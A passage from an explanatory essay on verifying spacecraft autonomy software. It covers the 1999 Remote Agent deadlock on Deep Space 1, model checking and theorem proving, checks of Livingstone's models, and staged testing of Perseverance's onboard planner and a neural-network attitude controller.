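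In the daemon, this fault might only cause a delay, because the next change anywhere on the spacecraft would wake it. The version that flew was worse because it involved two tasks, here called A and B, that took turns waking each other. A checked for a signal from B and found none. B then sent its signal and went to sleep until A replied. A had missed the signal, so it went to sleep to wait for it. Each would now signal only after hearing from the other, so neither could ever wake, a condition programmers call a deadlock.

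### Five days in May

The team had expected three weeks for the experiment. On 6 May an unrelated problem put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and the recovery and preparations for an asteroid encounter in July left only one week. The project therefore skipped a 12-hour confidence-building trial with a plan made on the ground and went straight to the two-day scenario.

Telemetry confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May that the Remote Agent was in control. The planner searched for its first plan along a different path from the one its developers had seen on the ground, which worried them, but the plan was correct. The team later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. The Remote Agent went on to make a new plan in response to a simulated camera fault, take navigation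 pictures and start the ion engine.

By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday it was clear that the engine had not stopped when it should have. The executive was blocked, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. Controllers collected information using the executive's low-level commands, which still worked. They then ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met. By late afternoon the team had traced the problem to a missing critical section.

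The engineers wrote a patch, designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight. The project accepted the scenario but refused the patch, because the patch had been tested too little and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur in six hours. The change board had reasoned the same way before the flight. The old program had a known fault, but it also had a long test record, which the patched program lacked. The team also prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the executive blocked again.

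The Remote Agent did not block on Friday 21 May, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent, which then had the wrong state for the engine. Bernard and colleagues say that nobody established the cause. The team had known that lost messages could mislead the Remote Agent, but had decided that repeating messages regularly was beyond the scope of an experiment. The error did no harm, and the run met the remaining objectives.

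JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports 29 hours of operation at the start of the week and six on Friday. Using this total of 35 hours instead of Chien's 48 would reduce the chance of failure calculated earlier from 38% to about 30%.

That calculation makes the deadlock less surprising. After 300 hours without a failure, the fault could still occur as often as once in 100 hours, and at that rate it had an 18% chance of appearing in the first 20 hours of flight. JPL also quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, as saying the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If each run had been representative of the flight, the same statistics would put the chance of the bug appearing in one flight at no more than about 0.1%. But most of the formal tests used simplified simulators, whose timing differed from the spacecraft's.

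### The weekend search

While the team was recovering the experiment, the model-checking group at Ames offered to help. On the Friday morning it received the executive's source code, with a challenge to see how long formal methods would take to find the bug. The group gave itself the weekend to find it. Its only contact with the Remote Agent team that week had been a few emails, and it knew just that the failure involved an exchange of signals between two processes.

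The group split in two. The first half read the code and by Saturday afternoon had picked out about 700 suspicious lines. It explained their structure to the second half without saying where it suspected the fault was. By Sunday morning the second half had written a small model in Java, and the model checker reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

Java PathFinder, the tool they used, came out of the 1997 exercise. After spending 12 person-weeks on a model, the group built a program to translate Java into SPIN's language automatically. This time someone still had to turn the executive's Lisp into Java by hand, so the tool saved only part of the labour. Writing the model took two hours according to Havelund and colleagues, or three according to Pecheur, and most of the effort went into understanding the Lisp.

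The event counter in the real program keeps growing, which would give the model an unlimited number of states, so the group also simplified the model by making the counter return to 0 after 2. This could hide an error, because after three events the counter looks as if nothing had happened. The group later used another tool to replace the counters with true-or-false statements such as "the recorded value equals the current one". That tool uses an automatic logic checker to ensure the simplified program still includes everything the original can do.

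The weekend's work is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected bug, but weaker evidence that model checking would have found the bug before launch, because the group knew that a bug existed and roughly what kind it was. Members of both halves of the group also noticed that the code resembled the faulty daemon from 1997, which helped them decide what to model.

### What the case leaves open

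The 1997 model check could not have caught the deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The group that ran the check also had neither the task nor the resources to examine the whole executive. SPIN had found the same error in similar code, so it would very probably have found this one too if somebody had taken the weeks needed to model it.

A simpler precaution, a careful review of the newer code, might also have caught the error. Nobody searched that code for the pattern that the group had reported in 1997, a check followed by an unprotected wait. In 1999 people recognised the pattern by reading the code, before they had run any tool. They knew what to look for because SPIN had found an earlier example, so such a review would still have relied partly on model checking.

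The case is also weak evidence of how well normal flight software testing works, because the Remote Agent was an experiment and did not have to meet the normal testing standards. Stricter testing might have exposed the deadlock, although more hours on the same testbed might only have repeated the task sequences that did not trigger it.

The flight also does not show what such a fault would do to a spacecraft that depended on its autonomy software, because a single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could switch the Remote Agent off completely. The deadlock kept the engine running too long and caused a delay of a few days.

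Muscettola told JPL that the bug showed why the team had tested the software in space and not only on the ground. The team's report, which he co-wrote, also recommends formal methods for the general-purpose engines, including the executive. The tests had focused on the spacecraft models and exercised the engines only as a side effect. Models change with each mission, but the engines stay largely the same, so several missions could share the cost of checking them thoroughly.

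## The case for proof before launch

A model checker can try every order in which concurrent tasks might run, including the one that caused the deadlock on Deep Space 1. Pecheur made this argument around the time of the flight. Testers have to restart the program for each new run, but a model checker can return to any point in a run, branch off from there, and skip states it has already examined. In 2000, model checkers could search millions of states within hours.

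Model checking can also begin before there is a program to test, so engineers can catch errors in the design, when they are cheapest to fix. Pecheur gives the example of Silicon Graphics, which used a related technique to design chips that worked on the first fabrication run, something the company had never managed before.

A group of British researchers that includes Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis argues that nobody can list an autonomous system's correct decisions in advance unless its environment is very simple (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems*, 2021). But engineers can still try to prove that every decision obeys certain rules.

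### How a model checker searches

Suppose a spacecraft has a fuel line with a heater and a valve. Fuel could freeze in a cold line and block it, so the valve must never be open while the line is cold:

□ (valve open → line warm)

To check this property, an engineer first decides what counts as a state. Here it is the condition of the heater (on or off), the line (warm or cold) and the valve (open or closed), which gives eight combinations. The engineer then picks the initial state, with the heater off, the line cold and the valve closed, and writes down the transitions, the moves that the model allows:

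- The controller can switch the heater on at any time, but can switch it off only when the line is warm.
- The controller can open the valve only when the line is warm, but can close it at any time.
- A cold line warms up while the heater is on, and a warm line cools down while the heater is off.

These rules look safe, because the valve never opens on a cold line. The model checker starts from state A and applies every allowed move to every state it finds:

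| State | Heater | Line | Valve | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | cold | closed | B |
| B | on | cold | closed | C |
| C | on | warm | closed | D, E |
| D | on | warm | open | C, F |
| E | off | warm | closed | A, C, F |
| F | off | warm | open | D, E, G |
| G | off | cold | open | (breaks the property) |

After five moves the checker reaches G, stops, and prints the route it took, which is called a counterexample:

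A → B → C → D → F → G

The heater warms the line, the valve opens, the heater switches off while the valve is still open, and the line cools. An engineer might respond with a new rule that the heater can't switch off while the valve is open. This removes the move from D to F, but the checker finds another way to G:

A → B → C → E → F → G

This time the heater switches off first, and the valve opens while the line is still warm. A second new rule allows the valve to open only while the heater is on, which removes the move from E to F. On the next run the checker finds only states A to E, so it reports that the property holds.

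The spacecraft can move among those five states forever, in endlessly many orders, so no number of tests could cover every run. The checker covers them all because the possible next moves depend only on the current state. Once it has tried every move from all five states, a longer run can only repeat moves it has already checked.

But if the heater can also fail while the valve is open, the move from D to F becomes possible again and the property no longer holds. Pecheur therefore considers it too optimistic to say that model checking proves a design correct. He notes that some people call it a falsification method because it can prove designs wrong. He adds that the leading checkers in 2000 dealt only with the order of events, so they could not have used the fact that a line takes an hour to cool, for example. The tools that did account for durations could not yet handle models of realistic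 size.

### Searching sets of states

A checker that visits states one at a time runs out of time or memory on large systems. Symbolic model checking works with whole sets of states, each described by a logical condition. For the repaired fuel line, the search looks like this:

| Moves so far | States reached | Condition that describes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | heater off, line cold and valve closed |
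| 1 | A, B | line cold and valve closed |
| 2 | A, B, C | valve closed, and either line cold or heater on |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | valve closed, or else heater on and line warm |

A fourth move adds no new states, so the last condition describes every state the system can reach. The checker combines that condition with "valve open and line cold" and finds that no state satisfies both.

After the first move, the set is twice as large, but its description is shorter. Adding 100 switches to the spacecraft that could start in any position and had no effect on the fuel line would multiply the number of states in each set by 2^100 without changing the conditions in the table.

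Symbolic checkers usually store these conditions as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a chart of yes/no questions in which branches that continue in the same way are merged, which often keeps it small. According to the website of NuSMV, a rebuilt version of the symbolic checker SMV, this makes it possible to verify systems with more than 10^20 states. In the worst case, a diagram can still grow exponentially, and engineers may have to simplify the model as well. Researchers who used NuSMV on a satellite's attitude and orbit control software devoted much of their attention to such simplifications, according to the 2021 review by Cardoso and colleagues.

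### How theorem proving differs

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical argument, often an induction. For the fuel line, the engineer shows that a statement is true in the initial state and that no move can make it false, so it is true in every state the system can reach.

The induction fails if the statement is just the property itself, that an open valve means a warm line. State F satisfies the property because its valve is open and its line is warm, but the line can then cool, which leads to G, where the property is violated. The repaired system never reaches F, but the induction has to cover every state that satisfies the statement, including those the system can't reach.

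The engineer therefore needs a stronger statement, such as "the valve is closed, or else the heater is on and the line is warm". This one survives every move:

- The valve opens only when the heater is on and the line is warm.
- The heater can't switch off while the valve is open.
- The line can't cool while the heater is on.

The other moves, such as closing the valve, cannot make the statement false either. The statement also implies the original property, which completes the proof. The symbolic checker found the same condition automatically, but a person using a theorem prover often has to think of it, which can take a lot of skill on a real program.

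Theorem proving can give more general results than model checking. The same proof works for a spacecraft with any number of separate fuel lines, whereas model checking requires the number to be fixed in advance. Pecheur concluded that theorem proving could in principle handle any design, but in practice suited small designs and expert users.

Researchers have mostly preferred model checking to theorem proving. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, report a survey of work on autonomous robots published between 2007 and 2018, with 32 uses of model checking and 3 of theorem proving. They suggest that model checking is easier to explain to the people paying for a system, because it sounds like exhaustive testing, and that theorem provers are hard for non-experts to use.

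Theorem proving has still been used in some space software. The 2021 review describes a project on an algorithm for grasping space debris. Working from plain English requirements and an existing Python program, researchers wrote a formal specification and a version of the algorithm in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. Another team used the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant to formalise a security-related part of PikeOS, a commercial operating system also used in spacecraft electronics. Each project covered one well-defined piece of software, not a complete spacecraft.

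### Checking Livingstone's models automatically

In 1997 the Ames group spent about 12 person-weeks building a model of the Remote Agent's executive by hand. If every check takes that much work, few projects will do one. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons avoided most of this work for the diagnosis engine, Livingstone, because it already relied on a model.

Livingstone's model of a valve, for example, has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. The flow through the valve can be off, low, nominal or high, and one rule is that a closed valve has no flow. Other rules specify how commands change the mode. The model already consists of states and transitions, so a program can convert it into SMV's language without anyone simplifying it first. Pecheur and Simmons wrote a translator of about 4,000 lines that converts both the model and the properties to be checked.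 It also turns SMV's counterexamples back into Livingstone's terms, so spacecraft engineers don't have to learn SMV's language.

The most common mistakes in these models concern transitions. In each mode, exactly one transition should apply at every step. Suppose a closed valve can receive the command "open", the command "close" or no command, and an engineer has written these two transitions:

- If the command is "open", the next mode is open.
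- If the command is not "close", the next mode is closed.

The command "open" triggers both transitions, so the valve would have to be open and closed at once. The model also allows any component to fail at any moment, and a failure is now the only way to satisfy the model. Livingstone could then diagnose a fault in a valve that had just opened normally. The command "close" triggers neither transition, so the model doesn't determine what the valve does next. Engineers can check a whole model for both mistakes with two ready-made properties, disjointness and completeness.

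They can also check that something remains possible, such as reaching each mode or recovering from a fault. Some of these checks take probability into account. A fault with a probability of 1 in 100 scores 2, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 3, and the scores of simultaneous faults are added together. An engineer can then check whether the system can recover from every combination that scores below 3. The scores are rounded, so the method is approximate, and Pecheur and Simmons say it cannot replace a precise probability calculation.

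Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 ran to several thousand lines. Model checking a translated version of it revealed several bugs, all minor, that extensive conventional testing had missed. This shows that model checking can find bugs that remain after testing, but not that it prevented a serious failure.

A larger trial took place at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, where engineers were developing a plant to make rocket fuel from the atmosphere of Mars. The plant's Livingstone model had 7.16 × 10^55 reachable states, according to *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* (Pecheur, 2001). A checker that visited a million states per second would need about 2 × 10^42 years to visit them all. A modified version of the SMV model checker took 29 seconds to confirm that all 163 modes in the model were reachable.

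The standard version of SMV ran out of memory on this model. The modified version eliminated variables whose values followed from other variables, which reduced the diagrams from 588 yes/no variables to 379. The structure of the model also helped, because components such as tanks and valves can receive many commands and fail in many ways but rarely go through a long series of steps. Every state of the plant was within three transitions of the start, so SMV needed only a few steps, each with an enormous set of states.

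In a later overview, *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, Pecheur gives a smaller figure of 10^17 states for an earlier version of the plant model, which ordinary SMV handled in under a minute. He adds that the Kennedy engineer in charge of the trial faced a steep learning curve. The translator removed the need to write SMV code, but someone still had to decide which properties to check and interpret the counterexamples. According to *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence* (2001), the trial also produced a new ready-made check for whether the variables in a model depend on each other as they should.

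Even a perfect model is of little use for diagnosis if the spacecraft has too few sensors. A valve that is stuck closed looks just like one that is closed on purpose until it receives a command to open. To find such cases, Pecheur and his colleagues had a model checker run two copies of a model side by side with the same commands and the same sensor readings. If one copy can have a fault while the other is healthy, no diagnosis engine could use those readings to tell the two apart. The checker analysed large models of space vehicles within seconds. Engineers can use the result to add a sensor while the spacecraft is still being designed.

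### Why the engine and its model need separate proofs

All of these checks examine Livingstone's models and assume that its reasoning engine works correctly. Pecheur and Simmons compare the engine to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the computer. Most programmers trust their compiler and look for mistakes in their own code. The model is likewise the new part on each mission, so mistakes are more likely there.

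Pecheur considers theorem proving more appropriate than model checking for an engine such as Livingstone, because the engine consists of a few well-documented algorithms that work through large data structures in a mostly fixed order. Model checking suits the model, which describes many components that can change at the same time.

Checking both together would be far harder. Livingstone keeps a record of past states, so for a plant with 10^55 states, a history of n steps has about 10^(55n) possibilities. By the estimate in Pecheur's 2001 talk, the total is this number multiplied by the plant's own 10^55 states and by 10 to 100 states for the program that drives it. With a history of two steps, the total is at least about 10^166.

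This division of labour leaves a gap if nobody proves the engine correct. The Livingstone work assumed that it was. That may be reasonable for an algorithm that experts have studied for years, but the deadlock on Deep Space 1 was in the executive, which was also a general-purpose engine.

Planner models can have errors of their own. The Ames group hand-translated a small planner model for a robot into the languages of three model checkers, and Pecheur reports that the analysis found several flaws that testing had missed. One of the checkers, SMV, took 0.05 seconds, and the other two took about 30 seconds each. The translations left out all the model's timing information, although timing is a large part of what a spacecraft planner has to get right.

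Even if engineers have proved that the model is accurate and that the engine never produces a plan that breaks its rules, the planner may still fail to find a plan when one exists. Suppose a spacecraft has two hours for a photograph and a radio session, each of which takes an hour. The photograph can happen at any time, but the ground station is available only in the first hour. A simple planner that always schedules the photograph first will put it in the first hour, find no room for the radio session, and stop without a plan, even though both tasks would fit if the photograph were in the second hour.

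In logical terms, this planner is sound but not complete. Searching every possibility would make it complete, but real engines rely on heuristics. Pecheur therefore proposed also examining the engine and the model together, using the analytic testing described earlier.

Pecheur and a colleague later built Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that runs the real diagnosis engine with a simulated spacecraft and works through every combination of commands and faults a scenario allows. After each step, it compares the engine's diagnosis with the fault the simulator introduced. He reports that the tool worked on a 535-component model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. Because the tool runs the real program, engineers don't have to wonder whether an error comes from a simplified model. As with other analytic testing, the results cover only the scenarios that someone has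 written.

### Proving that an agent makes the right choice

Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues design autonomy software so that its decisions are easier to verify. They put the high-level decisions into a rational agent, a program that stores its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. A belief is information the program treats as true, such as "the rover is at waypoint A". A goal is a situation the program tries to bring about, and an intention is a series of actions it has selected to achieve a goal.

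In one example from Cardoso and colleagues, an agent controls a simulated Curiosity rover as it travels between four waypoints on Mars. At waypoints A and D, the rover takes pictures with its arm retracted and its mast raised. At B and C, it extends the arm to handle soil and rock, and lowers the mast to protect it from the weather. The agent's program is a set of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For instance, when the rover finishes a movement, if the agent believes that the rover is at A and that it is time to leave, the agent lowers the mast and starts turning the rover towards B.

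The researchers then used a model checker to prove properties such as this one:

□ (the agent chooses to move to A → ◇ the agent believes it is patrolling A)

The proof concerns only how the agent's choices relate to its beliefs. It doesn't show that the rover ever gets to A. If the wheels slip or the navigation system makes an error, the agent may believe it is at A when it is somewhere else.

This limited aim makes the proof manageable. Nobody can list every arrangement of rocks on Mars, but an agent's choices may depend on only a few dozen beliefs. For a spacecraft with an instrument that must avoid the Sun, engineers could try to prove this:

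□ (the agent believes the Sun is within 50° of the instrument → the agent doesn't turn the instrument towards the Sun)

Other engineers would then have to show separately that the Sun sensor is accurate and that the spacecraft turns as the agent commands. If the instrument were damaged anyway, investigators could rule out the agent's decision and look at the sensor or the control system.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. For example, a car that breaks the speed limit might have the wrong limit in its memory, or it might have judged that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. The car's speed is the same in both cases, but the remedies would be different. If the system represents its beliefs and intentions explicitly, investigators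 can see which case occurred.

The group's model checker, AJPF, also runs the agent's actual code, so nobody has to build a separate model by hand. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which grew out of the work on the Remote Agent. The 2021 review lists two other uses of this approach: an agent that brings a simulated satellite into low Earth orbit and keeps it there, and a group of four simulated spacecraft that explore asteroids.

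These examples show that the method works on small agents in simulation. On the real Curiosity rover, a system called AEGIS selects targets for one of the instruments without waiting for instructions from Earth. According to Cardoso and colleagues, its developers tested it thoroughly in simulation and again on Mars, but published no formal verification of it.

### A contract for each component

An agent is only one part of a spacecraft's software, and the other parts may not suit the same method. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, propose to give each component a contract made up of assumptions about its input and guarantees about its output. If the assumptions hold, the component must eventually deliver what it guarantees:

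for every input i and output o: assumptions(i) → ◇ guarantees(o)

Their example is a planetary rover that has to inspect a series of locations. A vision system processes the camera images, a planner produces a set of possible routes to the next location, an agent selects one of the routes, and a hardware interface sends commands to the wheels. The agent's contract looks like this:

- **Assumption:** every route from the planner includes the location that the rover has to inspect.
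- **Guarantee:** the agent selects a route from the set, and no other route in the set is shorter.

The agent's assumption has to follow from the planner's guarantee. If the planner guarantees only that its routes avoid obstacles, one of them might never reach the location. The agent could then choose that route as the shortest without violating its own contract. Engineers can find this mismatch by comparing the two contracts before anyone writes either program.

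Each component can then have the verification method that suits it. Farrell and colleagues suggest the following:

| Component | Testing | Tests in simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system | yes | no | no |
| Planner | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware interface | yes | yes | no |

They recommend combining several methods for the same component where possible. The contracts also show what each proof depends on. A proof that the planner avoids every obstacle in its map does not rule out hitting a rock that the vision system left out of the map, and in this example the vision system has been checked only by testing.

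Farrell and colleagues also propose a score for the whole rover. The table has 12 entries and 9 of them are "yes", so their confidence in the verification is 75%. The score helps a team see which methods it hasn't tried, but it isn't the probability that the rover will work. Ten tests of the vision system count as much as ten thousand, and a proof of one trivial property of the planner counts as much as a proof of all its important properties. The score also weights all four components equally, although a poor vision system could undermine the other three.

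## The case for staged testing and flight experience

Most autonomy software flown since the Remote Agent has had no contracts or proofs of this kind. In the programmes Chien surveyed in 2022, engineers put most of their effort into testing and into design and code reviews. The formal methods they used were usually static code analysers, which look for common programming errors without running the program. One exception was the Curiosity rover, whose developers also used SPIN to search critical code for faults in how concurrent tasks interact.

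The argument for staged testing is that engineers don't have to cover every situation before launch. They can restrict what the software may do at first, keep other safeguards in place as backup, and give it more freedom as results come in.

### Autonomy that flew on tests and reviews

The Autonomous Sciencecraft, software on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite, has the longest record. It analysed pictures on board and changed the satellite's plan to take more pictures of anything interesting, such as an erupting volcano. NASA approved it as a six-month demonstration, but it worked so well that it became the mission's main operations software and ran from 2004 to 2017.

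According to Chien, the developers tested the software's 100,000 or more lines of code in normal, abnormal and extreme scenarios, on platforms of varying realism. Reviewers also studied over 80 ways incorrect operations could harm the satellite. Five layers could each enforce the same flight rule: the operators' procedures, the planner, the executive, the ordinary flight software and the hardware. For example, if the planner schedules an instrument to stay on longer than a rule allows, the executive can reject the session, and if the executive fails too, the ordinary flight software can still switch the instrument off.

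Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The developers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's specifications. Those checks can catch a planner that breaks its rules, but if the specification contains the wrong time limit, both layers will enforce it. The lower layers probably protect better against that kind of mistake. Such mistakes are realistic, since Chien reports that most of the anomalies in operation were systems engineering problems that showed up in the software, and few were plain coding errors.

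AEGIS, which has chosen targets on three Mars rover missions, went through a similar mix of tests, reviews and static analysis. Scientists specify what they are looking for, the rover takes a wide-angle picture, and AEGIS finds matching rocks and points an instrument with a narrow field of view at one of them. Its developers tested it first on workstations and eventually on full rovers on Earth. A poor choice of rock wastes an observation but is unlikely to endanger the rover, so mission teams could accept more uncertainty than they would for a landing.

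Testing can be much easier on a simple spacecraft. IPEX, a small satellite that flew in 2013 and 2014, used the same planner as the Sciencecraft, but its flight processor ran Linux, so a test on a workstation closely resembled the flight. The satellite also had no active attitude control, so the planner had fewer constraints to satisfy.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

When Chien wrote his survey, JPL intended to hand the Perseverance rover's schedule to an onboard planner in 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the planner took over on 5 October of that year and that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly since.

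Previously, the ground team fixed the time of every activity in advance. They couldn't know exactly how long it would take to finish a drive or warm a cold motor, so they left generous margins. If an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake and used energy while it waited for the next one. Now the ground team sends a list of activities with limits on when each may happen. The planner sets when each activity starts, when to heat the equipment and when the rover sleeps.

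Replanning makes the outcome of a rover's plan much harder to predict, because each revision can change what the rover does for the rest of the sol (a Martian day). *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) explains that the planner revises its schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and also whenever an activity fails or takes an unexpected amount of time. In flight, it has replanned between 5 and 55 times per sol, averaging about 16.

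The developers dealt with part of this problem in the planner's design. The planner places activities one at a time and never moves one it has already placed, so it can miss a workable schedule, like the simple planner that always put the photograph first. In return, each run should take under 30 seconds on a processor with about one-fiftieth of a phone's computing power, and the ground team can know the order in which the planner will consider activities. The developers also rejected a feature that would have adjusted the planner to its own running time, because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity and testing.

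The developers even proved by hand that the planner can't run forever. An early design used a numerical search to work out heating times, and they replaced it with a table lookup that always finishes. They then showed that every other part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work. Reich and Chien list this under informal methods, but it shows that a programme built on testing can still use a proof where one takes little effort.

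The Sciencecraft and IPEX teams had mostly tested by varying an expected scenario. Reich and Chien judged that this wouldn't be enough for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex than those satellites and conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit. Their team therefore relied mainly on functional tests, each targeting one capability, such as heating, waking up or working alongside fault protection. To test heating, for example, engineers changed the simulated temperatures and the heating tables until the planner had to make the decision they wanted. This partly solves the problem Pecheur described, that testers struggle to steer autonomy software into a particular situation.

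Scenario tests came second, but they were unusually realistic because the rover had already spent about 500 sols on Mars. The team could convert plans that had already flown into scenarios and use measured temperatures and battery levels. The team dropped a programme of randomised tests because the flight data made it unnecessary. Reich and Chien add that randomised tests would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from landing, as a planner would be on any new mission that wants autonomy from the start.

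The team used four test platforms:

| Platform | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | the planner | developing test cases quickly |
| Workstation test set | the planner and the other flight software | most of the official tests, at eight times real time |
| Mission system testbed | the above and the flight computer | tests that needed the real computer |
| Vehicle system testbed | the above and the battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments | real driving, imaging and other activities |

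The campaign began in October 2021 and consisted of 182 test cases, many of them several sols long. It produced 59 problem reports. By February 2025, six more anomalies had occurred in flight operations.

### Half an hour in control, then a whole sol

The tests on Earth couldn't show whether the planner would behave the same way on the rover. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes three trials on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio sessions, heating and a period of sleep. In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering activities for an entire sol.

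In August the mission's staff rehearsed the whole process with the rover on Earth, from writing a plan to using its results for the next one. The first version of the planner in regular use could change when activities started and how long they lasted, but had to keep them in order. Once operators trusted it, the mission let it reorder activities, extend drives and add optional activities when there was time and energy to spare. Some of its capabilities have stayed switched off because their benefit didn't justify the work of verifying them and preparing operators to use them.

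Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 incident reports, of which Waldram attributes 25 to the new system, including its tools on the ground. Six of those 25 involved failed activities. He assigns the equivalent of one and a half of the six to the planner's own software, three and a half to the heating information in the plans, and one to a process on the ground. In one case, the team activated a plan over an unusual radio route, which exposed a flaw that made the software reject the file. None of the incidents led the mission to abandon the planner.

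*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. During that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores, including one from Cheyava Falls, a rock with possible signs of ancient microbial life. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in the rover's science productivity.

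The record is good evidence that the planner is useful and that its common faults are mild, but weaker evidence about rare, serious faults. The planner ran for 656 sols without an anomaly that forced a return to the old method. By the earlier formula, the rate of such anomalies could still be as high as one about every 220 sols, even if we ignore changes to the software during that period.

The planner also has limited power to do harm. People choose the rover's activities, and the planner mostly schedules them. Fault protection still runs underneath it, and the rover's command sequence can cut a drive short if the battery gets too low. A tested planner has succeeded on Mars within these limits, but the same planner with fewer safeguards might need stronger evidence.

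### From a simple simulation to orbit

With a learned controller, testing has more to do, because engineers can't simplify the decision rules or read them in advance. The framework that Hobbs and colleagues published in 2026 adds realism in six stages:

| Stage | What it adds | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | textbook equations of motion | weak designs, poor training and unusual situations that cause failures |
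| High-fidelity simulation | detailed models checked against spacecraft data | unexpected interactions, such as an actuator reaching its limit |
| Processor in the loop | the flight processor | problems with timing, computing load and message formats |
| Hardware in the loop | the control board, sensors and actuators | faults in the connections and differences between real and simulated devices |
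| Physical emulation | robots or low-friction platforms that move like a spacecraft | sensitivity to real noise, and problems with cameras or physical contact |
| Orbit | the spacecraft and its environment | anything the earlier stages left out |

A simple simulation is fast enough to run thousands of times, so it is a good place to find and fix obvious weaknesses. The controller should pass basic criteria there before anyone books time on scarcer equipment, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

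Physical emulation exposes the software to disturbances that nobody programmed. Two robotic arms might carry models of satellites around a laboratory, with one metre representing 1,000 metres in space. At that scale, a one-centimetre error in an arm's position becomes a ten-metre error that the software has to handle. This is much harsher than a real approach normally is, but it shows how the software deals with imperfect motion.

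Hobbs and colleagues insist that every stage must be closed-loop, meaning the controller's commands change its next inputs. Suppose a faulty controller responds to a pointing error with a correction 2.5 times too large. A tester feeds it errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 degrees, recorded during an earlier run with a good controller, and it outputs corrections of 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 degrees. These go in the right direction and get smaller, so a tester who only checks that the software runs and gives plausible outputs may pass it.

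In a closed loop, each correction determines the next error:

next error = error − 2.5 × error = −1.5 × error

An error of 1 degree becomes −1.5 degrees after one command, then 2.25, −3.4 and 5.1 degrees. The spacecraft swings further from its target each time, so the fault is obvious after a few commands.

In *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, Anderson and Simske (2025) suggest that AI on crewed spacecraft should first run alongside the existing system without any control, so that people can compare its decisions with their own. This is safe and would expose many bad decisions. But the existing system would still determine where the spacecraft goes, so the comparison would not show how the AI responds to the results of its own commands. That requires closed-loop tests, and the next step they propose, giving the AI low-risk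 tasks such as environmental monitoring, could provide some.

### Searching for failures

Random simulations are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose a controller must keep an instrument away from the Sun during a run of five steps. At each step, its sensor has a 5% chance of reading one degree too high and a 5% chance of reading one degree too low. If the controller fails only when all five readings are too high, a run's chance of failure is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million.

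In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses the disturbances, in this case the sensor errors, based on how close the instrument came to the Sun in earlier runs. If every high reading brings the instrument a little closer, the program can try all three possible readings at the first step, keep the most harmful one and do the same at each later step. It would find the failure in 15 runs.

Real failures are rarely that easy to find, because an error that looks harmless now may cause trouble much later. The search program therefore often uses reinforcement learning, as the controller's training did, or explores a tree of possible disturbances. It gets a reward when the controller fails.

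Without another rule, the program might just break every sensor at once. Adaptive stress testing therefore also scores how likely the disturbances are. If a failing run contains disturbances x₁ to xₙ, each with a known probability, the program looks for the run with the highest value of

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ).

In natural logarithms, the failure with five high readings scores about −15. A failure with only two high readings and three correct ones would score about −6.3, so the program would rank it higher. Engineers then see the most plausible failure the search found, which is usually the most useful one to fix.

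A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the controller is safe, because it may not have tried the conditions that cause one. The search also needs many runs, so engineers mostly use it with simulators that need little computing power, where it can't find faults that depend on the real processor or hardware. Hobbs and colleagues used it in the first stage of their case study, together with combinatorial testing, which tries chosen combinations of conditions. The all-pairs tests of the Remote Agent's planner also worked this way.

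### A neural network's path to orbit

In the case study, the neural network with the 45-degree Sun rule chose pointing directions for a satellite about the size of a shoebox. The team trained the network, stress-tested it in a simple simulation, and then moved to a more detailed model of the satellite. Next, it ran the network on the spacecraft's processor, connected to that simulation. For the hardware tests, it added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove reaction wheels. The team skipped physical emulation, mainly because the experiment didn't involve cameras or other sensing that needed it.

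Far fewer tests were run as the tests became more realistic. Hobbs and colleagues report thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The Remote Agent's tests were also mostly of the less realistic kind.

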